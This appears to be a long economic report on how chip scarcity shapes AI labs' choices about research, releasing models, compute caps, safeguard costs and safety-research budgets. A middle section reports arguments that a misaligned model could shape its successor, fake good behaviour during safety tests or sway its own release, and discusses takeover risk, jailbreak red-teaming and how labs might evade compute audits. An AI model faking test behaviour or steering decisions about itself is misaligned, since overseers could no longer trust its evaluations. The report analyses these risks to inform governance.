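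A lab can probably shift much of its research compute to serving customers and back with little difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final training runs take about 12 percent of MiniMax's research compute, excluding its video models, which is close to OpenAI's ratio. Many of the other research jobs are small enough for a lab to start when chips become free and pause when customers return. A lab that withholds a model can therefore use the freed chips for research without waiting for its next big training run.

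### Selling an hour now to buy more later

The division of hours looks different when the lab considers what it can buy with its revenue. If it sells an hour for *r* dollars and an hour of chip time later costs *c* dollars, the sale pays for *r*/*c* hours later. Research is the better use only if

value of one research hour now > value of *r*/*c* research hours later

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a dollar of compute brings in. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is a little over $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, but the spending includes chips used for research, which brought in no revenue. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3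 billion for the first half of the year. If at most 27 percent of the $8.9 billion expense went on serving paying customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70. At unchanged chip prices, the revenue from selling one hour of chip time would then buy about 6.7 hours later, before subtracting the other costs of selling. The last hour sold may earn less than this average.

Research can beat that ratio when it improves every chip the lab will own. Suppose a lab will use a million chip-hours over the next year, and 1,000 chip-hours of experiments would reveal how to make all its chips 1 percent more productive. The discovery would be worth 10,000 chip-hours, or ten for each one spent, while selling the 1,000 would pay for only 6,700. If the lab had half as many chips, the discovery would be worth only five chip-hours for each one spent, and selling would look better. A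 fast-growing lab therefore has more reason to put research first.

But a lab that sells its hours can still do the research later. Suppose it sells the 1,000 hours, buys 6,700 more, and runs the same experiments after six months. It still gets half the year's gain, or 5,000 hours, and has 5,700 of the purchased hours left over. The total is 10,700 hours, slightly more than the 10,000 it would have gained by starting at once. If the experiments have to wait more than about seven months, doing them now is better.

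The choice also depends on the future price and supply of chips. If the lab expects chips to become a quarter cheaper, an hour of chip time sold today pays for about nine hours later instead of 6.7, so the lab should sell more now and do more of its research later. If the whole industry is short of chips and the lab can't get more for a year at any reasonable price, it can't use the revenue to replace the chip time soon enough, and doing research now becomes more attractive.

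Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If the company is already buying every chip it can get, another $1 million of revenue won't bring more chips this month. But over several years it needs revenue to meet its commitments for future compute and infrastructure, which Forlini puts at $542 billion to $567 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited accounts showing that OpenAI lost around $38.5 billion in 2025. A lab losing that much depends more on sales, or on investors who want to see sales grow.

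### What AI researchers expect labs to do

People in the field were already debating in 2025 whether labs would keep their best research models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven had published on the subject, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven were current or former employees of a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

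Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty took a clear position on the narrower question of whether labs would publicly release models that can substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

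In ten interviews, participants cited limited compute as a reason to keep models internal. One participant, a former scientist at a leading lab, suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would otherwise cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. That is $10 of value per dollar of compute, while Anthropic seems to earn $6.70 or more per dollar of compute from paying customers. If both numbers are right, research is the more valuable use of compute.

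The margin is small given how rough the remark is, and saved salaries are a doubtful measure of value because a lab that gets $1 million of extra research labour may not have wanted to hire that many people. Automated researchers also need chips for experiments, not just for their own reasoning, and participants named compute as a limit on automated research in 11 interviews. Once a lab has enough automated researchers to keep its experimental chips busy, another one adds little, so the last $100,000 of compute may return far less than the first.

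The most common argument for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A rival with access to a strong research model could use it to catch up, directly or through distillation. Chip scarcity also encourages labs to withhold models, but the competitive reason would remain if chips were plentiful.

In ten interviews, participants cited financial pressure as a reason to release models publicly, and in the same number they cited limited compute as a reason not to. The founder of a start-up said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. A scientist at a leading lab pointed to the gains from trade, since labs know little about most fields outside AI and can earn more by selling to companies that know those fields. This fits the allocation rule, under which a lab should sell an hour of compute if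 its highest-paying customers can do more with it than its own researchers can.

A PhD student expected labs to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Labs would then earn more from each chip they use to serve the public, while their own staff kept the strongest model.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons than of how common each view is. The sample was not random, only about one in seven of those invited took part, and a single author coded the themes. Limited compute and financial pressure came up equally often, but that doesn't measure how strongly each affects labs. Later evidence does support the claim that labs want chips for research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making automated AI research the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic could still release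 some strong models, but serving customers clearly has to compete with research for its chips.

### Whether keeping a model inside is safer

If a lab withholds a dangerous model from customers but uses the freed chips to run it internally, the danger may move inside the lab rather than shrink. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in 2025 that a company could automate its research in secret, and outsiders would not notice if it lost control of its systems or if a small group gained great power.

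The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a sharper version of the argument in mid-2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying a model's public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. It describes AI takeover as a repeating two-step process. The lab first uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the successor, which takes over if it is both able and motivated to do so. Otherwise, the lab uses the successor to build the next model.

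The catastrophe happens after a public release, but by then it may be too late to prevent. The model that did the research has shaped its successor's goals. If that earlier model was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend, the successor may be too, and safety tests just before release may not catch the problem. A very capable successor could fake good behaviour during the tests or influence the decision to release it. Competition would push the lab to release it anyway, and thieves could steal it.

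Delay also does harm in this account. The public and governments see only older models and underestimate how far the technology has come. Only a small group can use the strongest systems, and outside researchers can't study them or use them in their own safety work. Giving a few partners access recovers only a small part of the benefits of public release. If a model could automate most AI research, the author would even prefer that the lab release it publicly before using it for internal research.

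The post doesn't discuss the supply of chips, but a shortage strengthens its case. In the 100-hour example, withholding the new model raises research from 60 hours to 80, and the lab uses the withheld model for the extra work. A lab that delays a release for safety reasons could therefore build its next model sooner. If chips were plentiful, the gap between internal and public models would still grow during a delay, but withholding would not free more compute for research.

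Public release also lets other companies use the model in their own research, which speeds up the whole field and reduces the leader's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. Releasing a model during a shortage therefore slows research at the lab that made it, because customers take some of the chips, but may speed up research elsewhere. The net effect is hard to predict, though safeguards that stop outsiders from using the model for AI research would reduce the speedup elsewhere.

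The best argument for delaying public release is that it keeps a model, for a time, from people who want to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. If selected defenders get the model first, they can use the delay to repair weaknesses. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay helps against misuse over weeks and months. It leaves open whether delay helps over one to five years, because gradual releases show society the dangers and allow many more people to work on defence.

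These arguments mostly apply to different abilities. Delaying the release of a model by a few months protects people and gives up little if the model can help an attacker but can't do much AI research. But if a model can run most of a lab's research, restricting only public access still allows the more worrying use, which is inside the lab. The judgement can be hard. Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026 and had not released it publicly four months later, while the post's author thought it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training. A model that is dangerous in both ways calls for limits on internal use as well, and when chips are scarce, the most direct limit is on the compute used for research.

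### A proposal to move compute from research to customers

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow AI development by restricting research compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* included a temporary pause that governments could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommended a hard cap on a company's research compute over taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training.

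The most detailed plan came in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Each company would first log all its GPU-hours in a database, with the type of chip, the person or system using it, and the model and data involved. Because chips differ in computing power, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.

The company would then classify the work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities work is anything that helps make AI more capable, including safety research that has this side effect. It covers experiments, data generation, training, and using models internally for any of these. The other categories are serving customers, running safeguards, research that adds little to capabilities, and idle chips.

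The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial reports.

Once outsiders can trust the figures, a company or a government could cap the capabilities share. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company:

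| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Research would slow by less than the cut in its compute. In Gan's model of a frontier lab, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 20 percent would leave it at about 55 percent of its former pace. If research depended less on compute, it might keep 70 percent of its pace. If its pace were proportional to compute, it would keep only 30 percent.

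The cap applies to a share of the lab's total compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A lab that cut its capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent would then have as much research compute after ten months as it had before the cut, or after about 13 months with a cap of 15 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They say a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on stricter and more lasting rules.

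### How a cap would change release decisions

A cap on research would make it more expensive to withhold a model. If the 100-hour lab in the earlier example could spend only 20 hours on research, it would have to give the other 80 to customers, where its new model would add $3 an hour. Withholding the model would then cost $240, compared with $90 without the cap, because the lab could no longer move hours from customers to research.

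Someone persuaded by the AI Futures argument would welcome that pressure because it narrows the gap between internal and public models, but someone mainly worried about misuse would not. The lab could serve both goals by filling the extra customer hours with an older or safer model, but it would then give up the $240. Dean and Larsen's example also nearly triples the share for safeguards, which would help limit misuse if the lab released the stronger model.

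Labs may not accept a cap voluntarily. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to act together. This fits the allocation rule, because a lab that limits its research alone gives up valuable hours while its rivals keep theirs. Trustworthy disclosures would help by letting each company check that the others had slowed down.

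A policy that aims to increase safety research could also take the compute from customers rather than from capabilities research. Gan asks which source harms customers less for the same reduction in catastrophic risk. Taking chips from customers reduces the service they get now but doesn't delay better models. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will free up when it ends.

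Gan's baseline lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. When the lab modestly increases safety research, it loses less by taking the chips from customers if they will get more than 63.5 percent of the compute once capabilities research ends. Otherwise, it loses less by taking the chips from capabilities research. If capabilities research starts with more than about 64 percent of all compute, taking chips from it is always the smaller loss, because a small cut to such a large share hardly slows the research.

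Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 is above that level, with at least 73 percent going to uses other than serving paying customers. But this figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capabilities work could still be lower than that level. The answer also depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, which nobody has measured well. Gan's results are more useful for showing which facts matter than for setting a number.

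### Loopholes and the limits of an audit

A lab under a cap has a strong motive to get around it. In the 100-hour example with the new model released, the last permitted research hour is worth $13 and the last customer hour $7, so the lab gains $6 for each hour of research it passes off as something else. Without a cap, the lab would have moved hours between the two uses until the last hour of each was worth the same, and it would gain nothing from a false label.

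The simplest evasion is to do research on computers that the auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says hidden computing threatens almost any plan for slowing AI, including one that only limits internal deployment. Auditors therefore have to verify how many chips a company uses as well as what it does with them. Lifland also describes a less obvious route, in which a model that officially serves outside customers does AI research and the results get back to the lab. The lab could use a rival's public model in the same way.

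Another weak point is how work is labelled, because an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a lab has an incentive to emphasise the safety benefit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. Their definition is harder to exploit, but some useful safety work would have to compete for hours under the cap. They suggest that if auditors can't apply the distinctions reliably, the rules could stop exempting narrow safety projects and product development.

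Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional checks. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a lab with a 15 percent cap on research could secretly use up to 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the rules allow. That would still be far below the 66 percent in their example, so an imperfect audit could slow research considerably. It would be much less useful for enforcing a near-total ban, because a lab with a very large number of chips could still do a lot of research with 6 percent of them.

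## How scarcity affects safety testing and safeguards

Safeguards need chips, which become more expensive in a shortage. Anthropic's S-1, as Gan quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Screening requests and testing new models both draw on that pool. Larsen and Dean's invented company gives safeguards 4 percent of its compute.

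### What a safeguard costs when every chip is busy

Suppose a safeguard increases the compute each request needs by a fraction *s*. A lab with spare chips can use them to serve the same number of requests, paying for the extra electricity. But if all its chips are already in use, it can serve only 1/(1 + *s*) as many requests as before, and it loses the value of the requests it can no longer serve.

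The lab in the earlier examples earns $4 per GPU-hour and has running costs of $0.50. If its customers use 100 GPU-hours, the safeguard costs:

| Compute added to each request | Requests a full fleet can still serve | Cost with spare chips | Cost with a full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | $0.50 | $4 |
| 5% | 95% | $2.50 | $19 |
| 23.7% | 81% | $12 | $77 |

The same safeguard costs six to eight times as much when a lab's chips are all busy than when it has chips to spare. The gap grows with the shadow price, which is the value of the lab's last GPU-hour. At a shadow price of $9, the heaviest safeguard would cost $172.

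A lab loses less revenue by wrongly refusing harmless requests when compute is scarce. A lab with spare chips loses nearly all the revenue from a request it refuses, while a lab with a queue of customers can use the chip time to serve the next customer and loses mainly goodwill. Scarcity therefore gives labs a reason to prefer blunt safeguards that refuse too much over precise ones that need a lot of compute.

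Testing before release is a one-off cost. It is the same whether the model then serves a thousand people or a hundred million, so it makes up a larger share of the total cost of a restricted release. In some of the hardest tests, a model works through long programming or research tasks, which need significant compute, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testing also takes time. Anthropic, for example, set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use it widely. A compute shortage makes each hour of testing more expensive, but it can reduce what a lab loses by waiting for the results, as with any other delay to a release.

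### How request screening became cheap

The best figures on how much compute safeguards use are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was trained on examples that a model generated from written rules. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as it was generated and could cut it off.

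About 183 people spent thousands of hours attacking an early prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The improved version used a smaller model and blocked 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model it protected blocked 14 percent on its own. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to inference compute. Sharma and colleagues estimated that overhead from costs per token on a sample of real traffic, assuming efficient software.

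A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a design that used much less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that read the request and answer together, which was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute. Then they split the work into two stages, with a small model checking every exchange and passing suspicious ones to a larger model. The small model still accounted for about 77 percent of the compute.

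The final design replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. For one mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs about 380,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier.

| Design | Compute (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
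|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

If the older system added 23.7 percent to the model's compute, the newest adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic puts the newest system's overhead at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. For the example lab with a full fleet, this lower overhead cuts the cost of screening from $77 to about $4, so a shortage gives the lab little reason to skip this safeguard.

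It is less certain that the newest design, which needs less compute, is harder to break. Attackers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four on average, but one or none about one time in nine. The newest design also explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent that Anthropic reports, because the older system in the comparison already refused only 0.073 percent.

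Other labs can probably make similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probes for Google's models with classifiers built from language models. Screening for cyberattacks may take more compute than screening for weapons, though, because defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so a probe might have to send much more of the traffic on for further screening.

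### Monitoring what AI agents do

Monitoring AI agents may now take more of labs' compute than screening requests does. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute. If that applied to everything the company runs, it would be like losing a sixth of its chips, or the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The loss would be much smaller if the 20 percent applied only to some training or internal work.

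A lab that withholds a model from the public still needs compute for safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes close monitoring of models the company uses internally, as well as protections for public release. Withholding a model saves the compute for screening customers' requests, but if the lab's own agents use the freed chips, it has more agent activity to monitor. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute that research requires, the value of that research falls from $9 to $7.50 per GPU-hour, which makes keeping the model for internal research less attractive.

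### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers also compete for chips, and OpenAI did not keep the best-known promise to protect their share. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The team never got close to that, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budget revisions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024.

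OpenAI's 20 percent promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute the lab had secured by 2023. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20 percent of today's total is 5 percent of the total a year later. The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

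This would be expected if a lab short of chips first cuts work that neither earns revenue nor makes its models more capable. But office politics may also have contributed. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in late 2023. Another source said the team had struggled for compute from the start.

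Anthropic published more precise figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure understates the total because it leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute for running safety classifiers. It also covers only one week, so it can't show whether safety research keeps its share when customers want more chips. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. It calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

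Some proposals would require much more. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above any public model in late 2026. It bases that share on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, but this is weak evidence of how much compute AI safety research could use well. A lab would also have the strongest reason to break a fixed commitment when chips are scarcest, because the compute reserved for safety would then be most valuable for other work.

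### Whether people or chips limit safety work

One objection is that safety work needs good researchers and ideas more than it needs chips, so a chip shortage would do it little harm. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of compute understates the effort put into it. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. It is not clear that more chips would have replaced his work.

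The objection is weaker for screening and monitoring, where the work grows with use. According to IT之家, one Anthropic system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff examine only the 50 or so most urgent. People couldn't read even the flagged transcripts, so monitoring on this scale depends on chips.

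Compute is also becoming more important for safety research as AI takes over more of the work. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Safety research received about 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI, twice its share of research compute overall. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also describes a goal for automated testing, which is to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find. The company said it had met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its system with bounties for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. A source told Kahn that a lack of compute was already holding back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas in 2023.

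The size of the safety benefit from extra compute is still unknown. Gan considers a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. It falls to 51 percent when a lab gives up 11.5 percent of its services to customers to free compute for safety research, using more of that compute early on. But both the 75 percent and the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge are assumptions. Gan finds that extra compute helps relatively little if most safety knowledge comes without dedicated compute.

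### Three responses to expensive safeguards

When safeguards are expensive, a lab can release the model with weaker ones, release it to fewer users, or withhold it until safeguards get cheaper. The premium model from the earlier example has 30 hours of demand at $6 an hour. Safeguards that add 23.7 percent to its compute need about seven more GPU-hours, which cost less than $4 if the lab has spare chips and about $28 if its fleet is full. Suppose the lab estimates the expected harm at $55 without safeguards and $35 with them.

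| Choice | Spare chips | Full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $165 − $55 = $110 | $60 − $55 = $5 |
| Release with safeguards | $161 − $35 = $126 | $32 − $35 = −$3 |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 |

If the lab has spare chips, it releases the model with safeguards. When all its chips are in use, it gains most by releasing the model without safeguards, but it withholds the model if a law or its own rules require them. A shortage can therefore make a lab reckless or cautious, depending on whether it is free to weaken its safeguards.

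Labs are most tempted to weaken safeguards when the harm falls on other people and outsiders can't easily tell what has been removed. None of the cases above is clear evidence of a lab weakening safeguards to save compute, though such a decision might leave little public trace. Anthropic's classifiers suggest that making safeguards more efficient is a better option. The first version's overhead and refusals limited its practical use, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the company then reduced the compute needed for screening without any sign that the classifiers had become easier to break.

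Releasing to fewer users works best when a few customers pay far more than the rest, or when most of the danger comes from people the lab can't identify. In the earlier example, with bids for ten hours at $12 and 20 at $3, serving only the high bidders with full safeguards earns $71 before counting any harm, while serving everyone earns $32. The lab can also check who these customers are, which takes staff time but may replace some screening. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos fits this pattern, but it also fits Thompson's commercial explanation.

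Waiting for cheaper safeguards makes sense on cost alone only when the current ones would use up everything the lab gains from a release. Leaving harm aside, that happens when

*s* > *r*/λ − 1

with *r* (revenue per GPU-hour) measured before safeguards and λ (the value of the best other use) as before. For the premium model, the limit is 50 percent with a full fleet and 1,100 percent with spare chips. A model that earns $4.50 an hour reaches its limit at 12.5 percent when the fleet is full, so an overhead of 23.7 percent would keep it off the market and an overhead of 1 percent would not. Below the limit, the lab does better to release the model with the expensive safeguards and replace them later.

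A lab is more likely to delay a release if it expects safeguards to need less compute soon. The extra compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent in only about a year. OpenAI's pause in August is the closest real example of a lab waiting, but OpenAI paused training, not a release. Anthropic saw no need to pause.

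## Pricing rules from electricity, airlines and other sectors with fixed capacity

Power companies, airlines and hotels also sell something they can't store, from capacity they can't expand quickly. An empty seat on tonight's flight can't be sold tomorrow, and neither can an unused GPU-hour. Since the 1940s, economists have studied how such sellers should set prices and choose between customers. Their rules can be used to predict how a lab short of chips would treat a new model if it cared only about using those chips well. Decisions that don't fit the predictions need some other explanation.

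### Peak-load pricing

French electricity demand in 2009 peaked at 92,400 megawatts for one half-hour on a February evening and fell to about a third of that at its lowest. Joskow and Léautier use these figures in *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment in Generation* to explain why electricity is hard to price. Demand was near the peak for very few hours in the year, so many power stations stood idle most of the time but still had to be paid for.

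In a 1949 paper, published in English in 1960, the French economist Marcel Boiteux worked out who should pay for power stations. When some stations are idle, another unit of electricity costs little more than the fuel, so the price should equal this running cost. When every station is at full output, the price should rise until demand matches capacity. Off-peak customers therefore pay only the running cost, while peak customers also pay for the stations. The company should add capacity as long as the extra profit at peak times exceeds the cost of building it.

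In Joskow and Léautier's example, fuel costs €50 per megawatt-hour and each megawatt of capacity costs €60,000 a year. If demand fills the capacity for 500 hours a year, the price in those hours has to average €170 per megawatt-hour to cover €50 for fuel and €120 for capacity.

The same reasoning gives a price for chip time at a lab that has bought the right number of chips:

peak price = running cost + daily cost of owning a chip ÷ hours a day when every chip is busy

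Suppose a chip costs $48 a day to own and house, and $0.50 an hour to run. If all the chips are busy for four hours a day, the peak price is $12.50 an hour. The peak price falls to $4.50 if they are busy for 12 hours, and to $2.50 if they are busy around the clock.

A large gap between the two prices can move the peak. If night-time chip hours cost only $0.50, customers may want more chips at night than during the day. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* shows that capacity should then be fully used in both periods, with its cost split between them. Suppose a lab divides the day into two 12-hour halves, and one daytime chip hour and one night-time chip hour must together earn $4 above running costs. Daytime customers would use 1,000 chips if they were free, and 100 fewer for each dollar charged. Night-time customers would use fewer chips if they were free, but their demand would also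 fall by 100 for each dollar charged.

| Chips wanted at night if free | Chips the lab should own | Daytime price | Night-time price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 550 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| 800 | 650 | $3.50 | $1.50 |

A lab that keeps its chips busy with research at night is closer to the second row, and its researchers should count part of the chips' cost when deciding which experiments are worth running.

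Wenders (1976), in *Peak Load Pricing in the Electric Utility Industry*, found that off-peak prices should almost always include some capacity cost when a company owns several types of power station. Steady demand justifies building stations that are expensive to build but cheap to run, so night-time customers cause some of that expense. The same reasoning largely applies to a lab with old and new chips if the new ones cost more to buy and less to run.

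Storage narrows the gap between peak and off-peak electricity prices but doesn't close it. *Peak-Load Pricing and Investment Cost Recovery with Duration-Limited Storage* (2026) models a day with four peak hours and 20 off-peak hours. Even with storage, peak electricity costs $182 per megawatt-hour, mainly because the price has to cover the cost of the storage. A lab can't store chip time, but it can move non-urgent work to quieter hours, and customers will want a discount for waiting.

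### What peak-load pricing means for a lab with too few chips

Few labs own exactly the right number of chips. Boiteux (2015), in *La vente au coût marginal*, first published in 1956, argues that a seller should charge every customer the marginal cost, whether or not capacity matches demand. A company that does this loses money when it has too much capacity, makes a large profit when it has too little, and roughly breaks even when it has the right amount. On a lightly loaded power line, for example, another kilowatt adds little to the energy lost on the way, so the marginal cost is low and the revenue doesn't cover the cost of the line. On an overloaded line, another kilowatt adds a lot to the losses, so the marginal cost is high and the revenue exceeds the total cost.

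A data centre is more like this power line than like an aircraft with a fixed number of seats. A lab can add more requests to each batch, but doing so slows everyone's answers. The cost of serving one more customer includes this delay to all the others.

Anthropic takes in at least $6.70 in revenue for each dollar of compute it spends on paying customers, which by Boiteux's reasoning could be a sign of a severe shortage. But Anthropic also has to pay for research and staff, and with few close rivals it could charge more than marginal cost even if it had plenty of chips. For companies that must cover fixed costs, Boiteux adapted a tax rule by the mathematician Frank Ramsey (Rochet, *Obituary, Marcel Boiteux*). Under this rule, a company adds the largest margins for the customers who respond least to price. If businesses are half as sensitive to price as consumers, their percentage margin should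 be twice as high.

The price should also reflect what another unit would cost now, whatever the company paid in the past. In Boiteux's example, a manufacturer considers moving to a region where old hydroelectric plants produce electricity for 2 francs a unit. The extra demand would require a new plant that produces it for 3.50 francs. If the company charges 2 francs, the manufacturer may move there even though the move costs the country more than it is worth. Existing customers should also pay 3.50 francs, because every unit they give up reduces the new capacity the company has to build. By Boiteux's rule, a lab that rented H100s before rents nearly doubled should have based its decisions on the new rent, even if its contract still had months to run.

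Customers also want stable prices. Boiteux gives the example of a company that needs a new power line every eight years. Capacity is short for the four years before each new line opens and ample for the four years after. He recommends charging a steady price based on costs when capacity matches demand, and using the current marginal cost only for occasional sales. When capacity is short, the steady price is too low to hold demand down, so the company may have to turn customers away. The problem is worse with customers who never see the changing price, such as subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee. *Reliability and competitive electricity markets* (Joskow and Tirole, 2007) works out the best prices and investment for a power system that rations such customers according to the current wholesale price. A lab's usage limits ration subscribers in a similar way.

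The main prediction is that a chip shortage at certain hours gives a lab little reason to withhold a model all day. If chips stand idle for most of the day, as in Zhu's simulation, the lab can offer the new model cheaply at those times and charge much more in the evening. It might still withhold the model if the model is so large that keeping it loaded takes chips away from other models, or if customers have no use for a service that is expensive every evening.

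### How many chips to keep for customers who pay more

Airlines sell cheap seats early to holidaymakers and expensive seats late to business travellers. If an airline sells too many cheap seats, it has to turn business travellers away, and if it sells too few, the aircraft leaves with empty seats. In 1972 Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed that an airline sell another cheap seat only if its price exceeds the revenue the airline can expect from holding the seat for a late booking.

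Let *y* be the number of seats the airline keeps for high payers and *D* the uncertain number of high payers who turn up. The airline should choose *y* so that

probability that *D* exceeds *y* = low price ÷ high price

Suppose a lab can sell GPU-hours now for $4 or hold them for customers who may pay $10 later. It expects these customers to want 40 hours, and their demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The price ratio is 0.4, so *y* is the number of hours that demand has a 40 percent chance of exceeding. In a normal distribution, this is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, or about 42.5 hours. At that point, holding one more hour has a 40 percent chance of earning $10, so its expected value is $4, the same as selling it now.

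If the lab has 100 hours and can sell as many as it likes at $4, its average revenue depends on how many it holds back:

| Hours kept for high payers | Chance of selling the last one | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | $519 |
| 40 | 50% | $600 |
| 42.5 | 40% | $601 |
| 60 | 2% | $559 |

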